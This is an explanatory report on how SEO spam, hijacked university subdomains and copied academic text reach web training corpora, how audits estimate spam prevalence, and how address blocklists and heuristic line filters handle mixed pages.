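# Spam and copied scholarly text in web training data: how filters handle it and what models learn from it

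## What these pages are and how they reach a training corpus

A large language model is a program that continues text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. For most models, the bulk of that collection is a web corpus, a body of text scraped from web pages. A few of the biggest companies run their own crawlers, but almost everyone else who publishes details starts from Common Crawl, a small non-profit whose public archive of web pages goes back to 2008. Baack reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that the archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes and supplied over 80% of the training data for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

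Some of what the crawler collects is search engine optimisation (SEO) spam, which is pages or text made to rank in search engines rather than to be read by people. Much of it consists of pornographic or gambling phrases. The archive also contains copies of academic pages, and sometimes one document holds both, such as a copied abstract followed by a string of adult keywords. Mixed pages, which combine spam with genuine text, are awkward for corpus builders because dropping the page loses the good text and keeping it lets the spam in. Their prevalence, the share of a corpus's documents or words that they make up, is poorly known.

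### From web page to training text

The path to a training corpus starts with a crawler, which requests a page, stores what the server returns and then requests the pages it links to. A crawler cannot fetch everything, so it has to prioritise. Common Crawl's largely automated process favours pages on domains that many other sites link to, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). Common Crawl also deliberately removes very little. For example, it keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it. Whoever builds a corpus from the archive is responsible for cleaning it.

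The crawler mainly stores HTML, the code a browser uses to draw a page. A text extraction program then strips out tags, scripts and styling to leave plain text. Better tools also try to guess which blocks are the main text and which are surrounding material, such as menus and footers.

Next, corpus builders usually keep only pages in the languages they want, then apply heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules that drop pages based on countable features such as length, repetition or listed words. Many also use a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores how closely a page resembles chosen examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles. Builders also remove identical pages and often near-duplicates, which share most of their text with another page. The order of these steps varies by project.

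Tokenisation then splits the surviving text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short phrases that the model processes and generates as single units. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Developers typically build it in advance with an algorithm that merges strings of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. A spam phrase that is frequent enough in the sample can become a single token, called a polluted token.

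During pretraining, a model predicts one token after another, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Standard pretraining gives every token the same weight in the loss, so unless developers add a label or a weighting, it treats a gambling slogan the same way as a sentence about enzyme kinetics. Filters therefore have to identify junk before training, and they can err by keeping it or by discarding useful text. Discarding a page also removes whatever the model could have learned from it. That may include safety-relevant knowledge, which is knowledge that could enable serious harm or that a model needs in order to recognise and avoid harm.

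### Why hidden text, menus and links survive extraction

Spammers often want search engines to read words that human visitors never see. The oldest trick is to give the text the same colour as the background. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) illustrates this with a few lines of code. Google's spam policies list other methods, including text behind an image, text that a style sheet pushes off the screen, and text with a font size or opacity of zero. In each case the words remain in the HTML like any others. An extractor that reads the HTML without rendering the page is unlikely to detect that black text sits on a black background, and rendering billions of pages in a browser would take a great deal of computation.

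Some hidden text carries an explicit instruction not to display it, which an extractor can look for. But many legitimate pages also hide text. Google's policies specifically allow tabs, folding sections, and descriptions that only screen readers for blind users read aloud, and a rule that deleted all hidden text would delete these too.

Menus survive because web designers code them in many different ways. Extractors identify them by clues such as short lines and a high density of links, and sometimes miss them. Baack lists menus, error messages and duplicate text among the things corpus builders have to remove from the raw crawl. Injected links are even harder to catch. When a spammer inserts a link into a genuine paragraph, the clickable words read as part of the sentence. Plain-text extraction usually keeps those words and discards the link's address, which was the best evidence of spam.

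With cloaking, the server sends crawlers one page and people another. Farooq describes two ways to tell them apart. The server can compare the visitor's network address with a list of search engines' addresses, or it can check the name that the visitor's software sends. The choice of method probably affects which page enters a corpus. A spammer who looks only for Google's addresses would send Common Crawl's crawler the spam-free page meant for people, while one who treats anything other than a browser as a crawler would send it the spam. Farooq does not measure which is more common.

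### Pages that exist to rank

The simplest kind of spam is the keyword-stuffed doorway page. A doorway page exists to rank in search and send visitors to another site, and keyword stuffing fills a page with search terms that form no coherent text. This worked because of how search engines scored text, which *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey of spamming techniques by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, explains with a measure called TFIDF. Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a term occurs in a text divided by the length of the text. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is larger the fewer documents contain the term; in the survey's simple version, it is the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the term. A page's score for a query is the sum of TF × IDF over the terms they share. If "apple" occurs 6 times in a text of 30 words, and in 4 documents out of 40, then TF is 0.2,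 IDF is 10, and the term adds 2 to the score.

A spammer can exploit this by repeating a few terms, which raises the page's score for a few queries, or by adding many unrelated terms, even whole dictionaries, which gives the page some score on many queries. Search engines have long used other signals as well and penalise crude keyword stuffing, but the pages still exist.

Content farms seek the same traffic with complete articles. 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* describes one that posted more than 62,000 AI-generated articles on an events site that the chip company Nvidia had apparently abandoned. The articles covered restaurants, eyelash salons, simple mathematics problems, video games and pornography. Visitors who clicked through from a search engine landed on a marketing site. The same operation had pages on domains belonging to Stanford,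 the broadcaster NPR, the American Council on Education and the US government's vaccines site. For a corpus builder, this material is in some ways worse than a list of keywords because it is grammatical and much of it is wrong. Google's AI-written search summary, for example, repeated the farm's description of a cat café that does not exist.

### Genuine pages with spam inside them

Essay mills, companies that write students' coursework for money, have placed advertising on real university pages. Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘infiltrating university websites’* (2021) reports that American researchers searched the .edu domain for links to 14 prominent essay mills and found 117 compromised university sites. A scan of Australian educational addresses found 179 instances. Attackers had inserted ghostwritten passages with links into student-service pages, redirected existing links to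 the companies, and posted recommendations in university chat forums. No break-in was needed at the University of Western Australia, which had accepted a notice for an essay contest in good faith from an organisation that claimed to be non-profit.

Jim Ridolfo, one of the researchers, called these small-sample studies to prove that this was happening, so the counts are a poor guide to the total, and they are now more than five years old. They are still useful as examples of the mixed pages that are hardest to spot, because a sentence or two of fluent advertising on a page about study skills has none of the marks of a keyword list.

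Spammers can also place text on a legitimate site without changing anything on its server. Many sites copy part of the web address into the page they return; a search page, for instance, may show the visitor's query in its title. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, studied spammers who write an advertisement into such an address and then post the link across the web so that search engines index the resulting page. They found about 11.9 million distinct advertisements, for drugs, gambling and forged diplomas among other things, on 60,638 legitimate sites, including 854 that belonged to well-known educational institutions and 1,144 that belonged to government agencies. The median advertisement was 46 characters long. A crawler that followed one of these links would presumably collect a nearly empty search page containing a line of spam.

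### Copied prose, scholarly and otherwise

A mirrored page is a copy of a web page at a different address. Academic text is often copied for legitimate reasons. Archives preserve it, indexes collect abstracts, and lecturers put papers on course sites. Others copy it to attract visitors to their advertisements. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe another use of copied text, which they call a honey pot. The spammer posts something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, and adds hidden links to a spam site. Other people link to the useful pages, and the hidden links pass some of the resulting reputation to the spam site. Copied lecture notes or papers would work just as well, though this is an inference from the method.

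The survey also explains why a spammer might mix real prose with keywords, a technique it calls weaving. The spammer copies existing text, such as news articles, and inserts spam terms at random positions. If the copied text is about something obscure, few other pages compete for the same searches. In terms of the formula, the spammer cannot make a word rarer but can choose text full of rare words, such as an academic abstract. The prose also dilutes the repeated keywords, so a check for plain repetition may miss them.

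A related method, phrase stitching, joins sentences from different sources. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a large number of such pages found on a handful of servers in Germany. Software had assembled them from well-formed German sentences, so each sentence would have looked normal on its own.

These works document borrowing from news articles, software manuals and collections of ordinary sentences, but none deals with scholarly text in particular. Spammers probably copy abstracts too, since abstracts are free, plentiful, grammatical and full of rare terms, though this is an inference.

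### How university addresses come to serve pornography

The use of academic addresses is much better documented. In April 2026 Alex Shakhov, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, found that someone had taken over subdomains at a long list of American universities and was using them for pornographic spam, which Google had indexed. EdScoop's *Threat actor hijacked subdomains at 30+ major universities, researcher found* gives the number of subdomains as 34 and names 34 institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Columbia and Johns Hopkins. (One of them, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, is part of a university that is also on the list.)

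A subdomain is a name under an organisation's main domain, such as one a university gives to a research project. An outsider can take one over without breaking into the university's systems. Suppose a project puts its website on a commercial cloud service under a name the staff chose. The university then adds a CNAME record to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, which makes the project's university address an alias for that cloud name. Years later the project ends and somebody closes the cloud account, but the alias stays. Anyone can look up the alias, see that the cloud name is free and register it, and visitors to the university's address will then get that person's pages. "There is no expiry date on a CNAME record," Shakhov wrote, and in his view most university IT departments keep no full inventory of their subdomains.

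Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, measured this practice over three years. They monitored cloud-hosted names belonging to companies, governments, universities and popular websites, starting with about 1.5 million in January 2020 and ending with 3.1 million. They downloaded the front pages at regular intervals and looked for sudden changes shared by many unrelated sites. They report 20,904 hijacks. Their detailed analysis covers 17,698 distinct names, of which 264 (about 1.5%) were university subdomains. Every hijack they found exploited a cloud service that lets customers choose the name. If the provider assigns addresses at random, an attacker would have to register repeatedly in the hope of getting the right one.

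Most of the hijackers wanted search traffic. About 75% of the HTML samples contained illegitimate search optimisation, and 62.13% of those used doorway pages, a little under half of all samples. These figures are approximate, because the researchers read 100 pages by hand and found the rest by matching keywords. Gambling, mainly for Indonesian customers, was by far the most common subject, followed by adult content. The gambling sites pay the hijackers a little for each page view, more for each new account and more again when the visitor spends money.

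Most of the doorway pages also carried gambling-related text from Wikipedia. This is the study's closest example of the mixed page, and it shows that combining spam with copied reference text is a routine commercial practice. The team also found a keywords meta tag on 41% of the 58,353 pages it checked for one, but those keywords probably do not reach a corpus, because the tag sits in a header that browsers do not display and text extractors normally skip.

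Frieß and colleagues counted about 492 million pages listed in 15,482 sitemaps (files that list a site's pages for crawlers), an average of nearly 32,000 per site. Nobody checked how many of these pages Common Crawl fetched, but it had time to fetch some, because more than a third of the hijacks lasted longer than 65 days and Common Crawl has usually published a new crawl every month or two. Antivirus vendors had flagged only 135 of the hijacked domains.

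Spammers take over these addresses for their reputation. Google does not publish its ranking formula, but the age of a domain and links from respected sites appear to help, and a subdomain inherits both from its parent. Of the hijacked names, 98.5% sat under domains more than a year old, and most sat under domains more than ten years old. Spammers have long bought expired domains for the same reason. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google announced policies against expired domain abuse and against site reputation abuse, where outsiders publish on a trusted site with little oversight from its owner. Common Crawl also favours well-linked domains, so the parent domain's links could plausibly help get the spam crawled too, but this has not been tested for hijacked subdomains.

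The practice has continued since. *Borrowed Trust* (2026), a report by the security firm Cyble, counts 163 organisations in more than 30 countries, again including government bodies, whose abandoned DNS delegations were serving Thai gambling pages in June 2026. In a case from October 2026, the network security company Infoblox found more than 850 unauthorised entry points under government and educational domains in Bangladesh, India and Mexico, according to CircleID's *Attackers Hijack Government and School DNS Records to Promote Illegal Gambling*. These attackers had access to the administration of the address records and created new subdomains themselves, so removing old records would not have stopped them. The institutions' own websites kept working as before, which made the new subdomains easy to overlook.

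### An invented example page

Later sections will use the following invented page for comparison. A university gave a soil chemistry project its own subdomain. After the project ended, the subdomain's alias remained, and a spammer took it over. One of the several thousand pages there contains the 300-word abstract of a real paper, copied from a journal's website, followed by 100 adult keywords with no sentence structure. A second version of the page has the same abstract followed by 300 keywords.

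Pornographic spam on university subdomains, copied prose next to spam, and long keyword lists are each documented. It is an assumption that they appear together with a scholarly abstract.

If each keyword is one word, spam makes up a quarter of the first version (100 words of 400) and half of the second (300 of 600). The share of tokens may well be higher, because tokenisers tend to break rare, misspelled and foreign words into several pieces. Extraction would most likely return the abstract and keywords as one continuous document, even if the spammer had hidden the keywords from human readers. The university's name would remain only in the page's address, which many corpora store with the text but which is not usually part of the model's training input.

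## Measuring how much of a corpus is spam

Web corpora are too big for anyone to read in full, so estimates of how much of a corpus is spam come from samples and automatic counts. The Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus that the AI company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, is small by current standards, but a person reading its documents at one a minute, day and night, would need 50 years to finish all of the roughly 26.5 million. Published estimates run from well under 1% to more than 80%. Corpora differ a great deal, but much of this spread comes from what people chose to count, which may be documents, lines, words, or only tokens of a certain length.

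### How an audit works

The auditor draws a sample of documents and asks people to label them blind, seeing the text but not its source or why it was chosen. If 6 of 300 random documents are spam, prevalence is roughly 2%. Random sampling works badly for anything rare. If spam makes up 0.3% of a corpus, a random sample of 1,000 documents contains three spam documents on average, and about one such sample in twenty contains none.

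To measure rare spam, the auditor writes a simple rule, such as "the address ends in this domain" or "the page has at least three matches with a profanity list", and a computer counts every document in the corpus that fits. The count is exact, but some of those pages will not be spam. People therefore label a fresh sample of the matching pages, shuffled with random pages from the whole corpus as a control, without knowing which pages the rule selected. The rule's precision is the share of matching pages that they judge to be spam.

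Precision is easy to confuse with recall, which is the share of all the spam in the corpus that the rule selects. A rule that selects only pages with forty repetitions of "free casino bonus" would almost never be wrong, and it would miss nearly all gambling spam. The two are related by

total spam = (pages selected × precision) ÷ recall.

An auditor who knows only how many pages a rule selected and the rule's precision can estimate only a minimum for the total amount of spam. Estimating recall requires looking for spam among the pages the rule did not select. Spam is sparse there, so this can take thousands of labels instead of dozens, and few auditors do it.

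### The Slovak audit

The most detailed recent example is *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026), which gave the exploratory work to an AI agent. The agent was the language model Claude Sonnet 5 with eleven read-only tools for querying the Slovak corpus. It could run unlimited counts but read no more than 300 documents per run. Its instructions did not name any type of defect to look for. Whenever it concluded that something was systematically wrong, it had to write a rule to select the affected pages and then count them.

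Three runs produced seven different rules. A native speaker then labelled pages from each rule blind, without seeing their addresses. A page counted as a defect if it was junk or was not mainly in Slovak. The speaker also labelled 25 random pages as a control and judged 2 of them (8%) to be defects.

| What the rule selects | Documents | Share of corpus | Defects among labelled pages | 95% interval for precision |
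|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on two free hosting domains | 1,408,437 | 5.32% | 14 of 19 | .51 to .88 |
| At least three profanity-list matches | 102,474 | 0.39% | 16 of 19 | .62 to .94 |
| At least three matches, address not .sk or .cz | 94,946 | 0.36% | 10 of 12 | .55 to .95 |
| More than five profanity-list matches | 52,354 | 0.20% | 20 of 20 | .84 to 1.00 |
| Pages on subdomains that begin "slo." | 73,835 | 0.28% | 1 of 14 | .01 to .31 |
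| Pages that three language identifiers call Czech | 44,251 | 0.17% | 17 of 21 | .60 to .92 |
| The same, without the two hosting domains | 31,795 | 0.12% | 9 of 17 | .31 to .74 |

The two rules for Czech text concern mislabelled language rather than spam. The other five are about spam, or were meant to be.

### A content farm that looked cleaner than the rest of the corpus

The largest finding is a content farm of 2,851 hosts on Google's free Firebase hosting service. The host names typically combine a phrase about money, such as the Slovak for "how to get rich", with some random letters. The pages join scraped fragments of financial glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers, and sometimes change language halfway through. This resembles the phrase stitching that Fetterly and colleagues described in 2005.

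FineWeb2's builders had already filtered this corpus by language, quality rules and near-duplication. Šuppa and colleagues checked why the farm got through:

- **Language score.** FineWeb2 keeps a page as Slovak if its language identifier gives a score of at least 0.667. The farm's pages average 0.98, presumably because most of the fragments really are Slovak.
- **Near-duplicates.** FineWeb2 puts these into groups. The average group size for farm pages is 1.00, so practically every page was alone in its group. Random recombination seems to have made each one different enough.
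- **Other language identifiers.** A later redistributor of the corpus ran three more identifiers over it. All three agree that the page is Slovak for 87% of the farm.

Stricter settings would not have helped. The researchers tried requiring a language score of at least 0.9, a duplicate group of at most two pages, and agreement among all three extra identifiers. Of the farm's pages, 1,220,394 (86.6%) pass this test, compared with 52.0% of the other pages. These thresholds would therefore have removed nearly half of the other pages and raised the farm's share from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

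The farm's share is also larger in words than in documents, because its pages are long. They average 1,011 words, against 438 for the corpus as a whole, so

5.32% × (1,011 ÷ 438) ≈ 12.3% of all words.

A model trains on tokens, so the share of words indicates how much of its training the farm would take up better than the share of documents does. The gap between the two can be much wider than this. Pages on the "slo." subdomains make up 0.28% of documents but 3.22% of words.

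Neither figure accounts for the rule's precision. If the share of pages judged defective, 14 of 19, is representative, defective pages on the two hosting domains make up about 3.9% of the corpus, with a range of 2.7% to 4.7% based on the interval in the table. The speaker judged the pages by their text, not their origin, so the five accepted pages may be legitimate websites that use Firebase, or farm pages written well enough to pass.

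An average over ten years of crawling also hides when the spam arrived. The farm is almost absent before 2022, rises sharply late that year and reaches 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. By the corpus's last crawl, from 2024, its share is down to 0.39%. The amount of spam in a Slovak corpus therefore depends heavily on which crawls it is built from.

### Three rules for the same adult spam

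Every page that the two narrower profanity rules select also has at least three profanity-list matches, so the three rules together select 0.39% of documents. Adding their separate shares would give 0.94%, because it counts some pages more than once. The pages are mostly lists of search tags and broken pieces of Slovak, repeated across throwaway domains. Of everything in the audit, they most resemble the keyword half of the invented soil chemistry page.

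Requiring more matches raises precision but lowers recall. With at least three matches, precision is 16 in 19, which implies roughly 86,000 defective pages. With more than five matches, all 20 labelled pages were defective, but the rule selects only 52,354 pages, so it finds only about 60% of the defective pages that the looser rule finds. Neither rule can select adult spam with fewer than three listed words, and nobody knows how much of that there is.

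A perfect score on 20 labels is also weaker evidence than it looks. Šuppa and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion estimated from a small sample. When every one of *n* labels is a defect, the lower end of the 95% interval simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + 1.96²), which for 20 labels is

20 ÷ (20 + 3.84) ≈ .84.

Given this result, the rule could still be wrong on one page in six. The speaker would have had to label 73 pages and find every one defective to raise the lower end of the interval to .95.

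The adult spam peaked at around 2.3% of an autumn 2020 crawl and had fallen to 0.06% of documents in the eight newest crawls. A rule written for it would have little to do on a corpus built only from recent crawls. (Profanity lists have other problems as filters, which the next section deals with.)

### The finding that the labels did not support

The agent also reported several hundred domains, apparently hijacked or repurposed, that served the same machine-translated health articles from subdomains beginning "slo.". One host's name suggests that it once belonged to an Indian medical college. The native speaker found 1 defect in 14 pages, no worse than in random pages from the corpus, and Šuppa and colleagues marked the rule as unsupported.

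The farm may still be real. The agent had seen the addresses, while the speaker saw only the text, which the agent also described as fluent and coherent. Fluent text about one subject mostly passes as usable. Also, 12 of these 14 labels were made before the researchers clarified, partway through the work, that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists to place links or keywords. Whether such pages count as spam depends on whether one judges the words or the reason for publishing them. For a model that learns only from the words, there is a good case for the speaker's view, though it leaves open whether the medical claims are true.

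Blind labelling, which hides each page's address, stops labellers from marking a page as spam because its domain looks suspicious. But it also makes spam on hijacked subdomains harder to identify, because the address is most of the evidence in those cases.

### Cost, and a simpler method that did better

Once written, the rules take 0.7 seconds on one machine to run over all 26.5 million documents. Classifying each page with the same language model would cost $3.42 per thousand pages, or about $90,000 for the corpus, and around $12,000 at token prices alone. This cost would recur with every new crawl.

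The comparison overstates the rules' advantage, as Šuppa and colleagues acknowledge. The rules are fast because other people had already computed language scores, profanity counts and duplicate groups for every page. A rule that had to search the text itself would be slower. A small trained classifier would also need far less computation than the large language model used in the comparison.

The agent did not outperform the best of the simpler baselines. For these, the researchers gave the same model the openings of 300 documents, chosen in a simple way, and asked it to propose rules without any tools. Choosing the 300 documents with the lowest language scores worked best. It produced four rules that the native speaker's labels supported, for $1.03, while each agent run produced two or three for between $2.21 and $2.84. This baseline's lead is narrow, and each baseline ran only once. It was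 tied with the best agent runs until the researchers restored some labels they had lost in tabulation.

Reading the openings of 300 random pages was enough to find the largest spam problem in the corpus, a content farm that made up 5.32% of documents. About 16 of its pages should appear in a sample of that size, and the model proposed a rule for the farm from the random sample. The agent added exact counts for the whole corpus and an explanation of why the filters had failed. Only the agent produced supported rules for the main body of adult spam, although the 300 pages with the most profanity-list matches would all have been spam of that kind.

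### Manual audits before and since

The best-known manual audit is *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021). Its 51 volunteers labelled about 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public datasets. At least 15 of the 205 contained no usable text. The audit drew attention to how bad data for smaller languages could be, and its advice to look at 100 sentences before using or releasing a corpus is still sound.

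Its figures for pornography depend heavily on how languages are weighted. In OSCAR, a lightly filtered corpus made from Common Crawl, 0.48% of sentences are pornographic if languages are weighted equally and 1.63% if they are weighted by size. For mC4, Google's multilingual corpus, the figures are 0.36% and 0.08%, so pornography is more common in its smaller languages. The samples are also too small to measure rare spam. By the same Wilson formula, a sample of 100 lines with no pornography gives a 95% interval of 0% to 3.7%.

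The audit is an incomplete measure of spam in general. Kreutzer and colleagues note that their labels had no category for text that is in the right language but unnatural, so auditors could have labeled a list of Slovak keywords on a Slovak page as correct.

Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) used such a category, unnatural text, when they checked their own multilingual corpus in *HPLT 3.0*. It covers word lists for search engines, heavy boilerplate and obvious machine translation. Native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. The 95% interval for unnatural text was 0 to 5% in English and 4 to 9% in Slovak. The Slovak range would fit the FineWeb2 results, though those come from a different corpus. Pornography was below 2% in most languages. An earlier inspection by the same project, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language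 Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), found a similar share, around 0 to 3%.

The unnatural category was very subjective. Of two people who labelled Czech texts, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%. A percentage from a single annotator, such as the Slovak audit's, may therefore depend heavily on who did the labelling.

### Three figures of about 2.2% for English

Models, rather than human readers, produced the largest recent counts for English. Three of these counts are about 2.2%, but each measures something different.

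In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified 200 billion tokens of English Common Crawl text that had already been cleaned with hand-written filters and deduplication. A small classifier, trained to imitate a much larger language model, assigned each page one of 24 formats and one of 24 topics. The "Spam / Ads" format made up 2.2% of tokens and adult topics 1.1%. These are the most useful English figures available, but they are imprecise. On pages where the large model was confident, the small one chose the same format about 92% of the time. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of all other text as spam, those errors would account for nearly half of the 2.2%.

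In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had the language model GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents in FineWeb, the English predecessor of FineWeb2. The model classed 2.23% of the lines as promotional or spam, and another 0.74% as offensive or inappropriate. Two people checked 726 of the lines and mostly agreed, but they could see the model's label while deciding, which probably raised agreement.

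The third figure measures sexual content, not spam. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes an analysis of 3 million pages in which a language model classed 2.2% of raw Common Crawl pages as harmful sexual content. All harmful categories together made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 3.9% of FineWeb and 2.11% of C4, an older filtered corpus. The 2.2% figure can't be converted into a spam rate because the category could include an ordinary pornographic story and exclude a gambling doorway page.

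The three results suggest that openly spammy text makes up a few percent of a filtered English corpus. They do not rule out the presence of a farm like the Slovak one, whose pages might pass as clumsy articles about money when judged one at a time.

### Very high figures for Chinese, and signs of change over time

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They built a tokeniser vocabulary from a sample of each corpus, then used a fine-tuned model, aided by web search results, to sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution. In 11 open Chinese corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.50% to 83.38% (for OSCAR). In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, it was 35.35% in February 2021, 34.83% in February 2024 and 79.52% in February 2026.

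Zhang and colleagues count only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these percentages are not shares of pages or of all tokens. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so the calculation leaves out most ordinary prose and keeps the long stock phrases common in spam. They also count "watch online" as pollution. At one point they describe 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot as adult content, which overstates what their method can show. The method gives 25.41% for mC4, while another estimate of pollution in mC4's Chinese text, covered in a later section, is 2 to 3%.

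The method is better for comparing crawls than for measuring the absolute level of pollution. Because the researchers treated each year's crawl the same way, the jump between 2025 and 2026 probably reflects a real change in what Common Crawl collected. The method also seems to agree with human readers where there is little spam. It gives 4.95% pollution for the Chinese part of HPLT 3.0, and people who read samples of that corpus put unnatural text at 2 to 8%. It does not work for English, because English spam phrases consist of several words, which a tokeniser normally splits up.

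Other languages also show that an audit can go out of date quickly. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compares South Slavic corpora crawled in 2021 and 2022 with a new version from 2024. Reviewers inspected the most frequent domains by hand and removed the bad ones, which eliminated 1% of texts from the older version and 15 times as much from the newer one. The paper names text generators as the likely cause but does not test this. Yiddish data mostly has different problems. According to *MameLoshnLM* (2026), at least 29.8% of the documents in mC4's Yiddish part appear to be machine-translated, and a further 21.9% are in Hebrew.

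### Mixed pages and copied abstracts remain uncounted

None of these audits measures how common mixed pages are, because of the methods they used. Wettig and colleagues told their model to choose the most prominent format when a page had several. The model would probably label the invented page with a 300-word abstract and 100 adult keywords as academic writing, including the spam. With 300 keywords, it could label the page as either academic writing or spam.

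The Slovak audit's guidelines have a "noisy" category for real content with debris around it, and noisy pages do not count as defects. A native speaker could reasonably have labeled the soil chemistry page noisy, which would have left it out of the defect count. The baseline method would have missed the problem because it gave the model only the first 400 characters of each document. The keywords come after the abstract, and a 300-word abstract is about 2,000 characters long.

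Labelling each line can separate the two parts of such a page. Henriksson and colleagues have such labels for 20,000 documents, but they report totals by line, not how many documents contain both spam and clean lines. Even that count would need careful interpretation, because it would group a newspaper article containing one advertising line with an abstract followed by pornography.

The closest available count of mixed pages is 18,887 documents with advertising boilerplate spliced into article text, about 0.07% of the corpus. It comes from an extra run of the Slovak audit with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and nobody has checked those pages by hand. One of the simple baselines also led to a supported rule for an advertising widget injected into pages on unrelated sites. So mixed pages survive filtering, but these two rules cover only advertisements in articles in one language and cannot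 give a total.

Mirrored academic pages are just as poorly measured. Wettig and colleagues found that academic writing makes up 2.7% of their English tokens, but a paper on its publisher's site and a copy on a spammer's site would normally get the same label. They had also removed many duplicates before counting. FineWeb2 records how many near-duplicates a page had, which would help find copies, but that number does not show which page was the original or whether the text was scholarly.

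If pages like the soil chemistry example made up one document in 10,000, an auditor would have to read about 30,000 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. A random sample of a few hundred is too small to measure how common such pages are. A rule could narrow the search, for instance by selecting documents from university web addresses that have several matches on a profanity list. The Slovak corpus already includes the address and profanity matches for every document.

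## Filtering by address and by hand-written rules

Most pipelines start with filters that take little computation, to shrink the crawl before heavier processing. Some check only a page's address, while others count simple features of its text. The best-known text rules come from C4, which Google built from an April 2019 crawl, and from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. Builders still use most of these rules in 2026. The rules work well on pages that contain only keywords, but a page that also contains a copied abstract passes most of them. Some arithmetic on the invented soil chemistry page shows why.

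### Lists of bad addresses

A blocklist names sites whose pages the builder discards without reading. Builders usually start with UT1, a set of lists sorted by subject that Fabrice Prigent maintains in Toulouse. Schools mainly use it to restrict internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), both people and software add to it, and Prigent updates it two or three times a week.

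Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. About 4.5 million are adult sites and only 1,365 are listed as online casinos, so the list offers little protection against gambling, the most common subject on hijacked subdomains. The team also found that common blocklists included harmless sites, such as popular blogging platforms, and removed those entries.

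They also checked the words in each address to catch sites missing from the list. They banned a page if an unmistakable string, such as the name of a pornographic site, appeared anywhere in its address, even broken up by dots or hyphens. Words like "porn" counted only as whole words, and milder ones like "webcam" counted only if the address contained at least two of them. The team left "ass" out of the first group because it would have matched every address containing "massachusetts".

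A blocklist misses the soil chemistry page because nobody has listed the university's subdomain. A blocklist can only include hijacks that someone has noticed, and antivirus vendors had missed nearly all of the hijacked domains described earlier. Blocking the university's whole domain would remove the spam, but also the university's own pages. Checking the address for adult terms works better, but only if the spammer put them there.

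Penedo and colleagues also blocked some good sites by name, including arXiv (a large archive of scientific papers) and a US government database of medical articles, so that their corpus would combine easily with separate, cleaner copies of that material. As a result, a spammer's copy of an abstract at another address can stay in the corpus even though the original arXiv page has been removed.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a blocklist that would have a better chance. Its builders blocked any host where the share of pages containing flagged expressions exceeded 0.005, presumably one page in 200. (A host is the full site name in an address, so a subdomain counts as its own host.) If the soil chemistry subdomain were in Japanese, nearly all of its several thousand pages would contain flagged words, and the list would block the whole host. The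 builders deliberately favoured recall over precision and acknowledge that their list includes many harmless sites. A hospital's website, for example, could easily exceed the threshold.

### Language identification

A language identifier is a small model that predicts a page's language, often from short sequences of characters, and scores the prediction between 0 and 1. Penedo and colleagues dropped pages whose best score was below 0.65, which usually had no natural text. *FLUX* (2026) uses the same threshold for English. C4 required a probability of at least 0.99.

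The soil chemistry page is entirely in English, so it should pass at a threshold of 0.65 and probably at 0.99. If the keywords were Indonesian, the first version would still be three-quarters English and more likely to pass than the second, which is half keywords and might fail. A high threshold can also remove good pages that contain formulas, code or quotations in another language.

### C4's rules for lines

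Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) list C4's main rules in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4 deletes every line that does not end in a terminal punctuation mark, such as a full stop, and every line with fewer than three words. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the minimum as five words. C4 also drops pages that have fewer than five sentences, contain "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or include any word from a public list of obscene words.

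What the punctuation rule does to the soil chemistry page depends entirely on its layout:

- If the keywords have their own line with no full stop, the rule deletes that line and leaves a clean abstract.
- If the keywords continue the abstract's last line, the rule deletes the abstract too. The page then has fewer than five sentences, and C4 drops it.
- If the spammer put a full stop after the last keyword, everything stays.

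The first outcome is as good as a filter can achieve on a mixed page, but it comes from an accident of formatting.

Other line rules depend on layout in the same way. Suppose each keyword is on its own line. Penedo and colleagues delete one-word lines, but they also drop the whole page if the lines their rules flag contain more than 5% of its words. On this page the flagged lines contain 25%, so their rules would remove the abstract too. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, removes lines with fewer than 10 letters and has no such limit at that step. On a Portuguese version of the page, it would delete most of the keywords and keep the abstract.

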